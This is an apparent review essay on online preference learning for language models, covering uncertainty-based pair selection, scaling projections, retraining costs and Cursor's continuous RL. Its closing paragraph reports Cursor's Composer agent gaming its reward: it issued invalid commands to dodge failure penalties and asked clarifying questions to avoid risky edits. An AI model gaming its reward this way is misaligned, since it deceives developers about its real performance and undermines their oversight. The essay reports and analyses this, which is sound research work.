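The idea had appeared before under other names. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) analyses AsymRE, a method from Meta that raises every signal by a constant, and shows that this also trains the policy to imitate answers from an older version of itself. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret the constant as pessimism, or caution about answers that are rare in the data. They prove that, with the constant, a policy trained on another model's answers can compete with any policy those answers cover well. Without the constant, their guarantee requires the answers to cover every policy the training could produce.

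Le Roux and colleagues object that a constant stabilizes training by partly ignoring bad answers, which limits how much a policy can learn before it needs new answers. They instead weaken the push against a bad answer as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. If the answer is now a tenth as likely as when it was sampled, the push is a tenth as strong. The limit on learning probably matters less in a run that gets new answers with every batch.

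### Comparing the answers the reward model is least sure about

The fourth method requires an estimate of where the reward model is uncertain. The researchers attached 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model, and each head gives its own score. Every head is the sum of a fixed random network and a second network trained on the choices. The heads therefore tend to give similar scores to answers like those already compared and different scores to others. They add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

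Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head estimates the probability that one answer beats the other, and the method sends the pair with the highest variance in these estimates to the simulator. This selects the pair the heads disagree about most, which may not be the most evenly matched pair. If half the heads give 10% and half give 90%, the variance is 0.16, and the simulator's choice helps to show which half is right. If every head gives 50%, the variance is zero, and the simulator's choice would probably teach the reward model little.

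In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement is two wordings of "positive". In the pair with the most disagreement, one answer is "positive" and the other is "neutral", so a choice between them gives information about the right answer, not just its wording.

### What the win rates show

The offline policy's win rate rose with more choices, but all three alternatives did much better. Online training with chosen comparisons was clearly the best. It produced the headline result, matching 200,000 offline choices with fewer than 20,000. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, notes that periodic retraining and plain online training also helped, but not as much. Asghari and colleagues plot the curves for periodic and online training but give no figure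 for the gap between them.

The main result, measured at 20,000 choices, can't be evidence against restarting, because the periodic method first retrains after 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Until then, it compares the SFT model's answers, as the offline method does.

After that point, the two methods differ in several ways besides restarting. The online method compares answers from a policy at most one batch old, while the periodic method's policy can be 400 batches old. The online method trains on the best and worst of 16 answers, and the periodic method on random pairs. The online method also has the nudge and makes an extra policy update on a second batch of prompts each time. Any of these differences could explain a higher win rate. A fairer test would add a run that keeps the periodic method's schedule and pairs but starts each period from the last policy.

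Asghari and colleagues' result shows that a continuous run doesn't have to fail as it did in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Wolf's continued policy trained for 6,000 steps against each fixed reward model, whereas Asghari's reward model learned from the newest answers after every 64 choices. But Asghari and colleagues measured only the simulator's preferences, not whether traits grew, as they can under continued DPO.

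The prompts were also in random order, so each batch resembled the ones before it. The online reward model could therefore train on each choice only once with little risk of forgetting earlier ones. Real users would be a harder test because their requests change over time, their standards may drift, and their choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula that both the simulator and the reward models use.

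### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices with their best method would match a billion offline. They fitted each method's win rate after n choices with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for the method. If b₁ belongs to offline training and b₂ to the fourth method, the gain in data efficiency grows in proportion to n^(b₂/b₁ − 1). For the gain to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, b₂ has to be about 2.2 times b₁. If it were only 1.8 times b₁, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

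The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices in the experiment and assumes that every method would approach a 100% win rate with enough data. Offline training compares only the SFT model's answers, so its win rate may well level off before then. In that case, no number of offline choices would match the other method, and the ratio would mean little. The 10-fold gain was measured, at least in this simulator, so it is much better evidence than the projected 1,000-fold gain.

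### Does choosing comparisons help elsewhere?

Other results on choosing comparisons are mixed. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that choosing comparisons greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but only the reward model learned in that work, while the language model stayed fixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistent gains in reward model accuracy and in picking the best of several answers.

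*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the policy generates answers instead of choosing among finished ones. For some pairs, it shifts one answer further in the direction the policy has moved from its reference model and the other back towards the reference. In iterative DPO, with a reward model in place of human annotators, this reduced the annotation and computation needed by more than 40%.

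In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, deliberately choosing pairs had almost no advantage over picking them at random. The experiments used online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and choosing the pairs made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Choosing helped mainly when training was fragile. With one safety-trained judge, random pairs lowered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's average benchmark score by 9.6 points, though results varied greatly between runs. Chosen pairs left the score unchanged. The researchers also found that a policy could win more than 90% of comparisons under a weak judge while its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Asghari and colleagues report no such benchmarks, so their win rates could hide a similar loss, although their judge was much stronger.

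Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested almost the same rule as the DeepMind team, along with several other rules. They had a language model judge answers from a pool of 30 models, then used the comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
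|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair made the policy worse than choosing at random. It made the reward model slightly better, but the difference was just below the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked best for both the policy and the reward model, and 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons of such pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random ones.

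These results may be compatible with the DeepMind experiment, because Asghari and colleagues use both kinds of pair. The simulator judges the most uncertain pair, which is used to train the reward model, and the policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which differ more clearly in quality. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model but couldn't make it competitive. Oh and colleagues trained their policies directly on the labels, so there was no reward model for the chosen comparisons to improve.

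### The cost of retraining on everything

Asghari and colleagues reject frequent restarts because they take too much computation. As a rough calculation, 200,000 choices at 64 per batch make 3,125 batches. Retraining on all the data so far after every 400 batches means passing over 400 batches, then 800, and so on up to 2,800, followed by a last pass over all 3,125. That totals 14,325 batch passes, about 4.6 times as many as a single run. Retraining every 100 batches would take about 17 times as many, and retraining after every batch more than 1,500 times as many.

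This calculation is only illustrative and leaves out the sampling of answers from the policy. The online method samples 16 answers, compared with two for the periodic method, and does so for two batches of prompts each time. If every policy batch has 64 prompts and each retraining makes one pass, the totals for the whole experiment are as follows.

| | Periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Batch passes for the reward model | 14,325 | 3,125 |
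| Answers used in policy updates | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |
| Answers sampled from the policy | 2.2 million | 6.4 million |

The continuous run clearly needs less reward model training, but it saves few policy updates and needs almost three times as many sampled answers. It mainly saves human choices, which are usually harder to get more of. A developer could also reduce the training each restart requires by using only part of the older data.

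### Updating often without updating constantly

If people supplied the preferences in a continuous run, training would have to wait for their choices after every training batch. This kind of delay led Stiennon and colleagues to collect labels in large batches instead. If the choices for each of the 3,125 training batches took an hour to arrive, the run would last about 130 days.

Training may not need a new policy for every batch of answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generated the answers. They never restarted the policy, and they judged answers with a fixed reward model for chat and a program for mathematics.

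| New weights for the model writing answers | Mathematics (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Updating every 10 steps worked about as well as updating every step, and on mathematics, updating every 100 steps did too. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit of fresh answers by collecting comparisons in moderate batches while one policy keeps training. The experiment didn't test whether a reward model would also work well with new human choices added that infrequently.

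Training was unstable here too, and some runs suddenly diverged. On mathematics, answers were more likely to shrink to almost nothing if the reference model stayed fixed, which supports using a moving reference in a continuous run. But adding supervised training on the preferred answers, which is similar to the nudge, made no difference. The researchers suggest that the preferred answers weren't losing much probability anyway, so the extra training had little to correct.

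They also found that a continued policy can forget. After they trained a mathematics-trained model further on chat alone, its Math500 score fell to 33.3%, lower than before any of this training. Training the original model on both kinds of prompt together gave 57.3%. The mixed model scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, at 65.6% against 78.8%, though the two scores came from different judges. Because the runs differed in data as well as starting checkpoint, the loss supports keeping old tasks in the mixture more than it supports restarting.

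The coding company Cursor has used continuous training with real users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25, and showing nothing scores zero, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accept them at a 28% higher rate.

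Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor released a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, after checking it for regressions. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The developers corrected both problems by changing how they calculated the reward, and they don't mention going back to earlier weights.
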